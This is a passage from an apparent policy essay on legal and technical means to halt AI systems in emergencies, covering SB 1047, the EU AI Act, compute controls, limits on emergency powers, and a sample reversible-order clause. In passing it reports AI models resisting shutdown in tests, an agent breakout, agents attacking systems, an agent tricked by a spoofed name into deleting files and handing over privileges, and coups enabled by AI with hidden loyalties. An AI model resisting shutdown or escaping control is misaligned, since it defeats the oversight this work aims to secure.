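After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, he found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 percent. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped the incident but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. In 506 of these, nobody had the authority to require one, and in 126 the technology was missing.

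| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Capacity missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, all kinds of harm | 5 | 30 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to emergencies, and they suggest that a power to order a stop would often be useless without a duty to make stopping possible. But the numbers are small, and Perez hadn't planned this breakdown in advance. Of the 30 agentic systems that nobody had the means to stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots, and only 6 were software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The physical harms are also mixed, since 18 of the 51 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

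The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority. That rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 were counted as missing technology instead, authority would be missing in 41 percent of the 632 cases. Perez accepts that some readers would classify many of them that way, because nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads.

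In 80 percent of cases, the two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly for their difficulty, and changed five. The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable, because there was no stop in 83 percent of the incidents that both models coded identically throughout.

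Only 32 of the 241 stops were automatic technical cut-offs, though the database may miss cut-offs that worked before any harm. In another 76, companies withdrew their own products. The rest came from agencies (58), courts (41), and platforms or cloud providers (34).

### The "full shutdown" duty in SB 1047

California came close to requiring developers to prepare for a shutdown. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run, the model itself, and every derivative the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to state in advance the conditions under which it would do so.

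The definition required operation to cease but didn't require deletion, so a full shutdown could have been reversible. However, the shutdown duty didn't specify what the developer had to save or how to restart. It also required only the ability to stop everything, so a developer could have complied with a single master switch. That would have left an official with the same all-or-nothing choice that Anthropic faced in June. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point because it also requires the means to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

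SB 1047 would have extended the duty to companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have needed a way to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. This would have provided a second way to stop a developer that had lost control of its model or refused to act. It would have been imprecise, because a cloud company can switch off machines but usually can't disable just one function of a model running on them.

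A developer carrying out a shutdown also had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Perez credits the bill with being the first proposal to recognize that stopping a system can do harm. But a developer selling access through an API may not know that a water company relies on its model. The requirement would have worked better if essential services had to register with their suppliers, so that the developer knew which customers to move to a fallback.

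Supporters of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, objected strongly to the bill's shutdown requirement. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models that might later be deleted. The final text partly addressed her concern, since the shutdown requirement covered only derivatives under the developer's control. Other parts of the bill still required developers to take reasonable care over the dangers of derivatives, which worried companies that couldn't supervise what strangers did with their models.

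Limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled was fair, because developers can't switch off a file on someone else's computer. But it also meant that publishing the weights would have freed a developer from most of the duty while making the model far harder to stop. No shutdown duty can fix this, so a legislature that wants to be able to stop a model has to decide before the model is released whether the developer may publish the weights.

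Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. None of these objections was specific to the shutdown duty. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but not to maintain a means of shutdown.

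### Europe's stop button and the companies' frameworks

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure, whatever they cost to train. The provider must build in this stop mechanism, document the system's oversight measures before sale and explain them in the instructions. If the documents are missing, a regulator can restrict the system. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

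The duty to supply a shutdown button can also fall on a company that is unable to make it work. Perez points out that a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, generally becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but it owes the new provider only information and reasonable technical access, mainly to help with certification.

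For general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. It lists losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as a systemic risk. A company that signs must restrict or withdraw a model if the risk is unacceptable, but the company itself decides whether it is.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly concern whether to train or release a model. Anthropic's framework commits it to delay development and deployment as needed in two of its three scenarios about competitors. Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI's provides for halting further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Perez, writing in early October 2026, finds that none of them provides for halting a model already running.

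Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer. It tells teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off individual features, and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. This would be a good basis for a legal duty, but the standard assumes that teams can already do these things and doesn't require anyone to build the means.

A regulator can't learn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published frameworks how quickly either company could disable one function, or whether it has ever rehearsed doing so. This gap doesn't prove that the companies can't stop their models. Anthropic withdrew two in June, and OpenAI shut one down in July.

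### Controls in chips and data centres

In tests, some AI models have resisted being shut down, so developers need controls that work without the model's cooperation. Possible methods include revoking an agent's passwords, cutting its connections, and using hardware controls.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated data-centre controls as facing no technical obstacle. These include switches that turn off chips and limits on the connections between them. It gave its lowest rating to controls built into the chips. It recommends that governments start work on both kinds well before they need them.

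In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine several such controls. Chips would stop after a set amount of computing or connect only in fixed groups, and large clusters could be shut down remotely or shut themselves down on passing a threshold. They accept that some of the hardware isn't ready. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. They want to prevent very large training runs worldwide. Controls based on the amount of computing would be much less useful against a finished model that misbehaved, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

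Another of their proposals, offline licensing, would also cover finished models. A chip would work only while it had a current licence, which its manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew periodically. Officials could then stop a cluster by letting its licences lapse, even if they did not know where it was.

The two-tier rule depends on emergency orders ending if officials do nothing. Chips that need license renewals reverse that default, because they stop working when officials fail to act. An official could shut down a developer by not processing its renewal, without presenting evidence or issuing an order that a court could review. A statute could reduce this danger by making renewal automatic unless an official had issued a formal order, and by letting any of several independent bodies grant it.

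### A switch that others could use

Building an off-switch also gives attackers something to target. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. An attacker who got into an AI developer's shutdown system could disable it before an emergency, or use it to cut off every hospital that relied on the model.

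Some attackers could trigger a shutdown without breaking in. In a case Perez describes, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A separate system that the agent can't influence should therefore check who sent a stop command and whether they had the right to send it.

A single switch controlling every large cluster would make a successful attack far more damaging. Whoever held it could also threaten developers without issuing an order, leaving the developers nothing to challenge in court. If exported chips had such a switch, other countries' hospitals and banks would depend on the goodwill of the government that controlled it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* concedes that its measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but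 argues that regulating dangerous systems after they exist would be much more intrusive.

Perez points out that one body can hold the right to order a stop while another holds the means of carrying it out. The law could require companies to maintain the switches and let officials order their use. Engineers could then check that each order was genuine, and the company could challenge it in court after complying. A developer might still refuse. If it rented its machines, officials could turn to the cluster operator, as SB 1047 would have allowed. If it owned its data centres, it would hold both switches, and officials might need to put a conservator on the premises.

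## Would the limit stop officials from misusing an emergency?

An official could obey the two-tier rule fully and still use it to gain power. Suppose that two weeks before an election, a minister suspends the models of every developer except one that supports the government. Engineers save every checkpoint and restart every model on time, but nobody can rerun the election. The rule protects models and companies from permanent damage, but it doesn't by itself stop the person who holds an emergency power from using it to stay in office, a problem lawyers have worked on since ancient Rome.

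### Power to preserve the old order

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) describes how the Roman Republic appointed dictators. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, the Republic's chief executives, to name a dictator. A consul couldn't name himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator held wide military and police powers for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. He depended on the Senate for money and couldn't start an offensive war. Romans named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the time limit.

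The Roman dictatorship had been out of use for more than a century when Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war, this time with no end date and a commission to write new laws. Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC. Both men commanded armies loyal to them personally, so a rule about terms of office could not stop them.

In his 1921 book *Dictatorship*, the German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished two kinds of emergency ruler. A commissarial dictator suspends parts of the constitution to save it and steps down when the danger has passed, while a sovereign dictator uses the crisis to replace it. The Nazi party, which Schmitt later joined, turned the first kind of dictatorship into the second. The Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, but only for four years. By 1937 parliament had no opposition members left, and it renewed the Act that year and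 again in 1939.

In *The Law of the Exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) define emergency power by its commissarial purpose, which is to end a threat and restore the interrupted legal order. They also point out that established democracies now rarely declare a constitutional emergency, and that their legislatures instead pass ordinary statutes giving officials temporary extra powers. The two-tier rule would be a statute of this sort. Courts can review such powers in the usual way, but the powers can outlast the emergency because no formal return to normal government marks their end.

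### Votes that get harder to win

Ackerman's remedy for lingering emergencies is a series of votes that he calls the supermajoritarian escalator. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, and for two weeks at most if it wasn't. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the votes, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. If all 435 members of the US House of Representatives voted, the thresholds would be 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes.

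Each vote would force a public debate, and the rising thresholds would give a veto to smaller and smaller minorities. A ruling party that needed the opposition's votes couldn't easily campaign as the nation's only savior. A president who expected to need those votes would also have a reason to use the powers with restraint from the start.

The plan suits terrorism better than AI. Ackerman thought that terrorist attacks cause panic, which fades, and do not threaten the existence of a stable democracy. But a faulty model may be just as dangerous in its ninth month of suspension as in its first. Under the 80 percent rule, 88 House members could still force officials to let it restart. The legislature could avoid this by passing an ordinary law about the model before the emergency order ran out, which is the kind of decision the second tier is for.

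### Do temporary powers end?

| Emergency power | Length of each period | Who can renew it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | One year | The president, by notice | The oldest began in November 1979 |
| Israel's state of emergency | Up to one year | Parliament, by simple majority | It dates from 1948 |
| El Salvador's state of exception | 30 days | Parliament | 57 extensions since March 2022 |
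| South Africa's state of emergency | 21 days, then up to three months | Parliament, by a majority and later by 60 percent | The government used another law for COVID-19 |
| US emergency energy orders | 90 days | The Energy Department | 61 orders in two years, after 21 from 1977 to 2024 |

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 (Little, History.com). The Act required emergencies to be renewed yearly and let Congress end one at any time by a vote of both chambers, which the president could not veto.

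Congress could once end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without sending the measure to the president. It lost that power because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that one chamber couldn't overturn a deportation decision by its own vote, because an act with legal force must pass both chambers and go to the president. In 1985, Congress therefore switched to joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions, and neither chamber reached the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

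The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, but counts differ and the records are untidy. The Brennan Center notes that no president appears to have ended or renewed a 1980 declaration about Iran. Another declaration, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because it was renewed late.

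Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* adds that Congress has neglected its duty to reconsider emergencies every six months. It quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, who wrote that the sanctions imposed after the 9/11 attacks became permanent without anyone deciding they should, because letting them lapse was "unthinkable" and reopening them was awkward.

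The American totals exaggerate the danger, since most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and groups. El Salvador's state of exception affects far more people at home. It began in March 2022 after gangs killed dozens of people, and Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) reports that parliament has extended it until at least 26 December 2026. It suspends the right to a defence, the time limit on detention without a judge, and the privacy of communications. Police and soldiers have detained more than 93,000 people. The government credits the measure with a steep fall in murders. Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026) cites a legal aid group's count of at least 580 deaths in custody, which parliament could not undo even by restoring every suspended right.

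Under El Salvador's constitution, suspended rights return automatically after 30 days unless parliament passes a new decree. But the country's constitutional court has ruled that nothing forbids one extension after another, according to Infobae's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba nueva prórroga del Régimen de Excepción en El Salvador* (2026). In *SEC v. Sloan*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court read a ten-day limit as forbidding successive extensions. Suspending the right to a defence in El Salvador also requires the votes of three-quarters of the deputies. Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reports that the 57th extension passed by 57 votes to one, with two deputies absent. That is 95 percent of the chamber, so the government would clear even the highest threshold in Ackerman's escalator every month. The escalator can restrain a government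 only if the opposition has enough votes to block an extension.

Israel's emergency has lasted partly because several ordinary laws, including one on the control of goods and services, give officials certain powers only during an emergency. Parliament would have to replace those laws before it could safely let the emergency end, and renewing the emergency each year is easier. An AI statute could create the same problem if routine regulation came to depend on emergency orders.

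South Africa's constitution has a short version of the escalator, requiring a simple majority to extend a state of emergency the first time and 60 percent for later extensions. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted about two years. A strict limit on one emergency power therefore does little if officials can use another with looser limits.

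American energy law has no escalator. In May 2025, a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay available for 90 days, and the department then kept issuing new orders (National Law Review, *Michigan v. DOE*). An appeals court ruled three to none in September 2026, almost sixteen months after the first order, that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). Even then, the plant's owner told reporters that it was still complying with a later 90-day order (Common Dreams, *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid*). Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency'* puts the net cost to customers at almost $300 million.

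These cases are famous because the powers lasted, so they can't show how often emergency powers end on time. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared countries more systematically, although *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their book, describes such research as extremely scarce. Their 2022 article, *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, and that human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They thought the most likely explanation for the additional deaths was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. These findings are correlations, and badly governed countries may also write permissive constitutions. But they are still evidence against assuming that stronger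 emergency powers lead to a better response.

### Do legal limits bind at all?

Some scholars would expect any version of the two-tier rule to fail when officials most wanted to break it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts can't restrain a modern executive in a crisis, because they know less than the executive, act later, and don't want to be blamed for obstructing it. Posner and Vermeule think that elections, public opinion and the need to be believed restrain a president more than statutes do.

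In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule makes a related objection to Ackerman's escalator, arguing that fear and party loyalty strong enough to make it necessary would also stop a legislature from adopting it or sticking to it. This objection is weaker against a rule adopted in a calm period, because legislators who don't know which party will hold power in the next emergency have a reason to limit emergency powers.

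Richard Pildes, another law professor, replied to Posner and Vermeule in 2012 that law and politics aren't separate restraints. Breaking a clear law hurts a president politically, and outsiders never see the many plans that presidents drop after their lawyers object. Truman's prompt return of the steel mills after *Youngstown* supports Pildes's argument. Breaking a precise rule should also do more political harm than breaking a vague one, because voters and journalists can recognize the breach.

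In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross proposes a different way to deal with rules that officials will break. He argues that judges who stretch the law to cover an emergency leave precedents that the next government can use. He would prefer that an official who truly has to break the law do so openly, and that the public then decide whether to approve or punish the act. The uncertainty should deter officials with weak reasons.

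Ackerman answers that lawlessness may escalate once officials treat it as a virtue, because they could stir up public fear to win approval. Gross's approach also works poorly for an act that can't be undone, such as deleting a model. If an illegal act gives an official control of the police or the courts, there may be nobody left to punish that official.

### How a suspension could help a small group

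A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies, and these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI systems better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and hacking could remove this check. They identify three dangers: AI workers loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly built into a system, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt such a coup.

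An official can create exclusive access by suspending everyone else's models. Suppose three developers have equally good systems, and one of them works closely with the president. An order that halts training at the other two for 14 days gives the favored company a two-week lead. Four consecutive orders would extend the lead to eight weeks, slightly longer than the median time a model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. Newspapers, courts or an opposition party might have been using the suspended models to detect hacking. Engineers could restore the models afterwards, but a coup might have succeeded by then.

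An official could do something similar by exempting the government's own systems. An order might withdraw a model from the public as too dangerous while leaving an intelligence agency free to use it. The exemption can be justified, for instance if the agency needs the model to defend the power grid. But if the order covers every commercial model, the government becomes the only user of advanced AI in the country.

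An order's timing matters too, because suspending a popular chatbot in the last two weeks of a campaign could cut voters off from a source they use to check what politicians tell them. Herman (2026) argues in *Despite President Trump’s Claims of Foreign Election Interference* that the US Constitution gives presidents no basis for taking over elections by declaring an emergency. But an official wouldn't need that power to suspend a chatbot, since the order would not formally concern the election.

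An official could gain more from the conditions for lifting an order than from the order itself. Anthropic's promises in June 2026 mostly concerned testing and security. A more ambitious official could ask a developer to remove a model's refusal to help with surveillance, or to supply a version that obeyed one office without question. A reversible order would then have given the official control that the second tier is supposed to withhold.

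A two-week suspension is far from a coup, and today's models can't replace an army. Removing the emergency power could also make it harder to stop a plot by the leaders of an AI company. If a company's executives had secretly trained a model to serve them, a fast order to suspend it might be the best defence available.

### Which safeguards would help

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that include giving several groups access to frontier systems, auditing those systems for hidden loyalties, and having governments buy critical AI from more than one independent supplier. Using several suppliers would make a selective suspension less effective, because the state would not depend on a single company even if that company took the lead. An emergency statute could add other protections.

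A rule of equal treatment would require an official who suspends one model to apply the same test to every comparable model, including the government's, and to explain in writing why any that fail can keep running. If Anthropic was right that other developers' models could produce the same exploit, the officials who restricted its models in June would have had to restrict those models too or explain why they could keep running. An official could still choose a test that only a rival's model would fail. Because some faults are unique to one model, a court would have to judge whether the official's explanation for choosing that test was honest.

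Publication is easier to enforce. The statute could require officials to publish every order within a day, with the developer's name, the event that triggered it, the end date and any exemptions. They could withhold the technical details of a flaw that attackers might use. Any promise a developer made in return for its release would be void unless officials published it too. If Posner and Vermeule are right that politics restrains executives more than law does, publication may be the most valuable protection, because voters and rival politicians can't react to an order they don't know about. It would protect much less against a group that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

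Outside review works best when the reviewers don't owe their positions to the official they review. Judges are independent but tend to defer to the government on security. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. Their members would have a strong motive to ask why a company friendly to the official had escaped an order, though they might also leak secrets or attack a justified order for political gain. A statute could also require a judge's approval for any order that would withdraw a widely used service from the public in the two months before a national election. Getting approval would take some hours, during which a dangerous model would keep running, so the official should still be able to isolate a model that was actively attacking something without waiting for the judge.

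A ban on reissuing an order should apply to the developer, not just the model. Otherwise, an official could suspend each of a company's products in turn. The ban should also cover orders made under other laws. In 2026 American officials used export controls and two procurement statutes against Anthropic, and a 14-day limit in a new AI law wouldn't have shortened any of those measures. Congress could make the new law the only legal way to halt an AI system in an emergency. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) sees an opportunity for Congress to start limiting executive emergency powers in general.

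Congress has tried an exclusive rule before, with mixed results. A 1978 law set out the only lawful way to wiretap for foreign intelligence inside the United States, and it generally required a court order. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorized wiretaps without one, and the program ran for four years before the *New York Times* revealed it. Several telephone companies cooperated with the government's surveillance, but Qwest refused to hand over its customers' call records because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. An AI developer whose engineers control its systems could refuse in the same way, and its lawyers could judge whether an order was legal much more easily if a statute named the only valid kind.

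## Can reversibility be defined clearly enough to bind officials?

A developer's lawyers can refuse an unlawful order only if the statute makes clear which orders are unlawful, and they may have very little time to decide. In June 2026 Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes. A legislature could write the limit on emergency orders in three ways:

- A general standard: "The official may order only reversible measures."
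- A closed list: "The official may suspend a training run, isolate a cluster or restrict access to a model, and may do nothing else."
- A list with forbidden effects: the same list, followed by "No order may give anyone a new copy of a model's weights, destroy the last copy, or transfer ownership."

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators do this before they issue a rule, so rules usually take more work to create than standards. Under a standard, people must work out what the law requires when they decide how to act, and a judge must do so again afterwards. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can more easily find out how a rule applies to their plans.

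A list of reversible actions is worth drafting for AI emergencies, even though legislators might spend months on it and officials might use it only once in ten years. A general standard would be quicker to draft, but an official would have to interpret it within hours, before any hearing and with an interest in the answer, and a mistake could be permanent.

### How each version fails

Under the general standard, an official could copy a model's weights and argue that the agency can always delete its copy. Since "reversible" can mean technically, legally, economically or informationally reversible, the official could pick the sense that suited the order. A judge reviewing the order while officials warned of a disaster might well defer to them, as the Supreme Court deferred to naval officers in the sonar case. The standard could also stop a cautious official from acting, because almost every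 pause causes somebody a loss that is hard to repair.

A closed list is clearer but can miss new situations. A list written before the July breakout at OpenAI might have let an official shut down every model involved but not block the shared software store the agents used to communicate. The official would have had to use a broader measure than the danger required.

A list can also permit too much, such as by letting an official isolate a cluster that runs a hospital's records. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. Drafters could add an exception for connections that registered hospitals use, but each exception takes more work to draft and gives officials more to read in an emergency.

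Loose wording can turn a list back into a standard, as "may include" does in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Defense Production Act is looser still, since it lets the president allocate resources in any way he deems "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that a government could in theory use those words to give chips only to developers that met its licensing conditions. The memo calls this use of the Act unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

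Forbidding specific effects makes it harder for officials to get around a list by renaming an act. An official who calls a copy "secure storage" has still given the agency a copy. The approach works only if the forbidden effects are few and easy to observe. A ban on "any permanent harm" would bring back the problems of the general standard.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration and doesn't come from any bill.

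1. **Trigger.** The Director may issue an order on written evidence that an AI system has entered a computer without permission, disabled a control meant to stop it, or copied its own weights, or that someone is stealing its weights. The evidence must also show that waiting for a court could allow deaths or major damage.
2. **Permitted acts.** The order may only suspend a named training run, disconnect a named cluster from outside networks, suspend access to a named model or one of its functions, or forbid anyone to delete, alter or move named weights.
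3. **Forbidden effects.** No order may give anyone a new copy of a model's weights or training methods, destroy the last copy of a model, checkpoint or log, transfer control of a company or its machines, or require a promise that outlasts the order.
4. **Duration.** The order expires after 14 days. Only a court may extend it, by up to 14 days at a time.
5. **No reissue.** The Director may not issue another order on the same facts. For a year, any further order against the same developer needs a judge's prior approval.
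6. **Preservation.** The developer must first save everything it needs to resume, unless saving it would prolong the danger. Companies that store this material must keep it until 30 days after the order ends.
7. **Review.** The Director must publish the order within a day, and within three days must give a court and the developer the evidence for it. The court must hold a hearing before the order expires, and the Director bears the burden of proof.
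8. **Restart.** The order must state what repair would end it. The developer may restart when the order expires, or sooner if a court finds that it has made the repair.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Standard alone | List alone | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency copies weights "for safekeeping" | Unclear | Forbidden, unless the list has a loose term such as "secure the weights" | Forbidden |
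| A 14-day order is renewed five times | Unclear | Allowed, unless the list limits renewals | Forbidden to the Director, allowed to a court |
| An isolated cluster also serves hospitals | Depends on what the official knew | Allowed | Allowed |
| A pause bankrupts a small developer | Depends on what the official knew | Allowed | Allowed |
| An order hits one company in the week before an election | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed if the trigger is met |

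The clause forbids the agency's copy whatever its purpose. It also forbids some harmless copies, such as an encrypted one held by a custodian who doesn't have the key. A legislature that wanted to allow this safeguard would have to write an exception.

Five renewals would extend a 14-day order to 84 days. The Director couldn't renew the order even once, so the clause rules out the practice that the Supreme Court ended in *SEC v. Sloan*. A court could renew it all five times, and the judge would have to decide each time whether the danger still justified the order.

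The hospital case is realistic, since Maldonado reports that, according to British lawmakers, hospitals were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Banning orders that endanger life would be a flawed fix, because an official often won't know who uses a cluster, and an operator could put its machines beyond the Director's reach by signing up one hospital. It would be better to require the Director to ask the operator which essential services depend on the cluster, and then to choose the least disruptive permitted act that would contain the danger. That duty is itself a standard, so a court would have to judge whether a less disruptive act would have worked.

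The clause also lets the Director order a pause that bankrupts a developer. Under the general standard, the developer could argue that the order was unlawful from the start, because anyone who had seen its accounts would have known it couldn't survive. But a ban on bankrupting companies would protect the financially weakest ones from any order, including companies that can least afford to guard a dangerous model. It would also give companies a reason to keep little cash. The clause settles whether the Director may issue the order, but a court still has to decide how soon to end it, and other laws determine whether the developer gets any compensation.

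In the election case, the Director could follow every paragraph and still act for political reasons. Suppose two companies' models have each broken into a computer during a test, and the Director suspends only the one whose owner supports the opposition, under an order that expires a week after the vote. Publishing the order and requiring a judge's approval before an election would both help, but somebody would still have to decide whether the Director had an honest reason for treating the companies differently, which no wording can settle in advance.

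### Do courts enforce narrow wording?

The best recent American evidence comes from tariffs. In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to tax imports from every trading partner. The total tariff rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The Act uses nine verbs for what a president may do to foreign trade and property, including "investigate", "block", "regulate" and "prohibit". It doesn't mention tariffs, but the government argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them.

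On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that if "regulate" were as broad as the main dissent suggested, the other eight verbs in the statute's list of powers would be "wasted ink". He noted that when Congress authorizes tariffs, it does so clearly and with careful limits. The Court could rule based on the list, without deciding whether the emergencies were real.

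The government had some precedent on its side. President Nixon imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports in 1971, and an appeals court later upheld it under the same words in an older law. The surcharge had a capped rate and lasted less than five months, but half a century later the government used it to defend tariffs with no limits. The Supreme Court refused to give one narrow ruling so much weight. An AI statute faces a similar danger. If judges excuse a brief order that goes slightly beyond the list, a later official could cite their ruling to defend a much bigger order.

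The tariff ruling is weaker support for limits on AI orders than it first appears. Tariffs are taxes, and taxation is one of Congress's core powers, whereas stopping a model is much closer to IEEPA's terms "block" and "prohibit". The Court also declined to say what else "regulate" allows, so a president might still be able to use IEEPA to halt a foreign company's training run. Three of the six justices in the majority wrote that even an emergency statute must clearly authorize a power of great economic and political significance. The other three thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough, so no majority adopted that principle.

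The list also took a long time to settle the dispute. Four appeals judges and three Supreme Court justices thought the list allowed tariffs. If the Act had said "this section does not authorize tariffs", the judges would have had almost nothing to disagree about. This is the best argument for adding forbidden effects to a list, at least for the powers officials are most likely to want.

Meanwhile, importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided, because the lower courts that ruled against the tariffs paused their own rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), by contrast, courts blocked a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt before officials cancelled any of it. Nothing therefore had to be reversed when the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law allowing officials to "waive or modify" loan rules didn't authorize the plan.

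A fixed time limit worked better than a court ruling in the next tariff dispute. After losing in February, the administration imposed a 10 percent worldwide tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs when the United States has "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. According to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026), a divided trade court held on 7 May that the trade deficit and similar measures didn't meet that condition. An appeals court put the ruling on hold, saying it "may be incorrect". The tariff ended in July anyway, because Section 122 limits such tariffs to 150 days.

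Judges could disagree about the trigger, but anyone could tell when the time limit had expired. The administration then imposed new tariffs under Section 301 of the same Act, so the policy continued after the time limit ended the earlier measure.

### Repaying $166 billion

Tariffs should be among the easiest government actions to reverse. The customs agency had records of about 53 million shipments by some 330,000 importers, and it could calculate what it owed each one, about $166 billion in total.

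The Supreme Court didn't say how to return the tariff money. A trade court judge ordered refunds on 4 March, and the customs agency said it would need 45 days to build a new electronic system, according to Luxton's *What Do We Know At This Point About The IEEPA Tariff Refund* (2026). CBS News' *Businesses starting to receive their IEEPA tariff refunds* (2026) reports that the first payments arrived on 12 May. One recipient got $10,000, about half of what she was owed. By early October the government had repaid about $126 billion, including interest, according to Mondaq's *Relief In Sight* (2026).

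The rest was harder to return because customs assessments become final. Mondaq's *After Learning Resources* (2026) explains that the agency can correct an assessment on its own only within 90 days. After that, the agency says it needs a court order, even if the tariff was illegal. The government accepts such orders for importers that sue but is fighting an order that covers everyone. Only about 7,000 importers have sued.

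The trade court estimated that about $30 billion could stay with the Treasury. The court believes the importers who haven't claimed are "overwhelmingly small" and find claiming too expensive or don't know that they can, according to a later *Tariff Recovery Litigation* update from Mondaq. In October the court let them proceed as a class. *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that their lawyers have since asked for automatic repayment.

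Refunds go only to importers. Many shoppers paid higher prices because of the tariffs, and Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs* reports that some are suing retailers, including Costco and Amazon, for a share of the refunds. Retailers can reply that they absorbed part of the cost and that nobody can trace a tariff to a single purchase.

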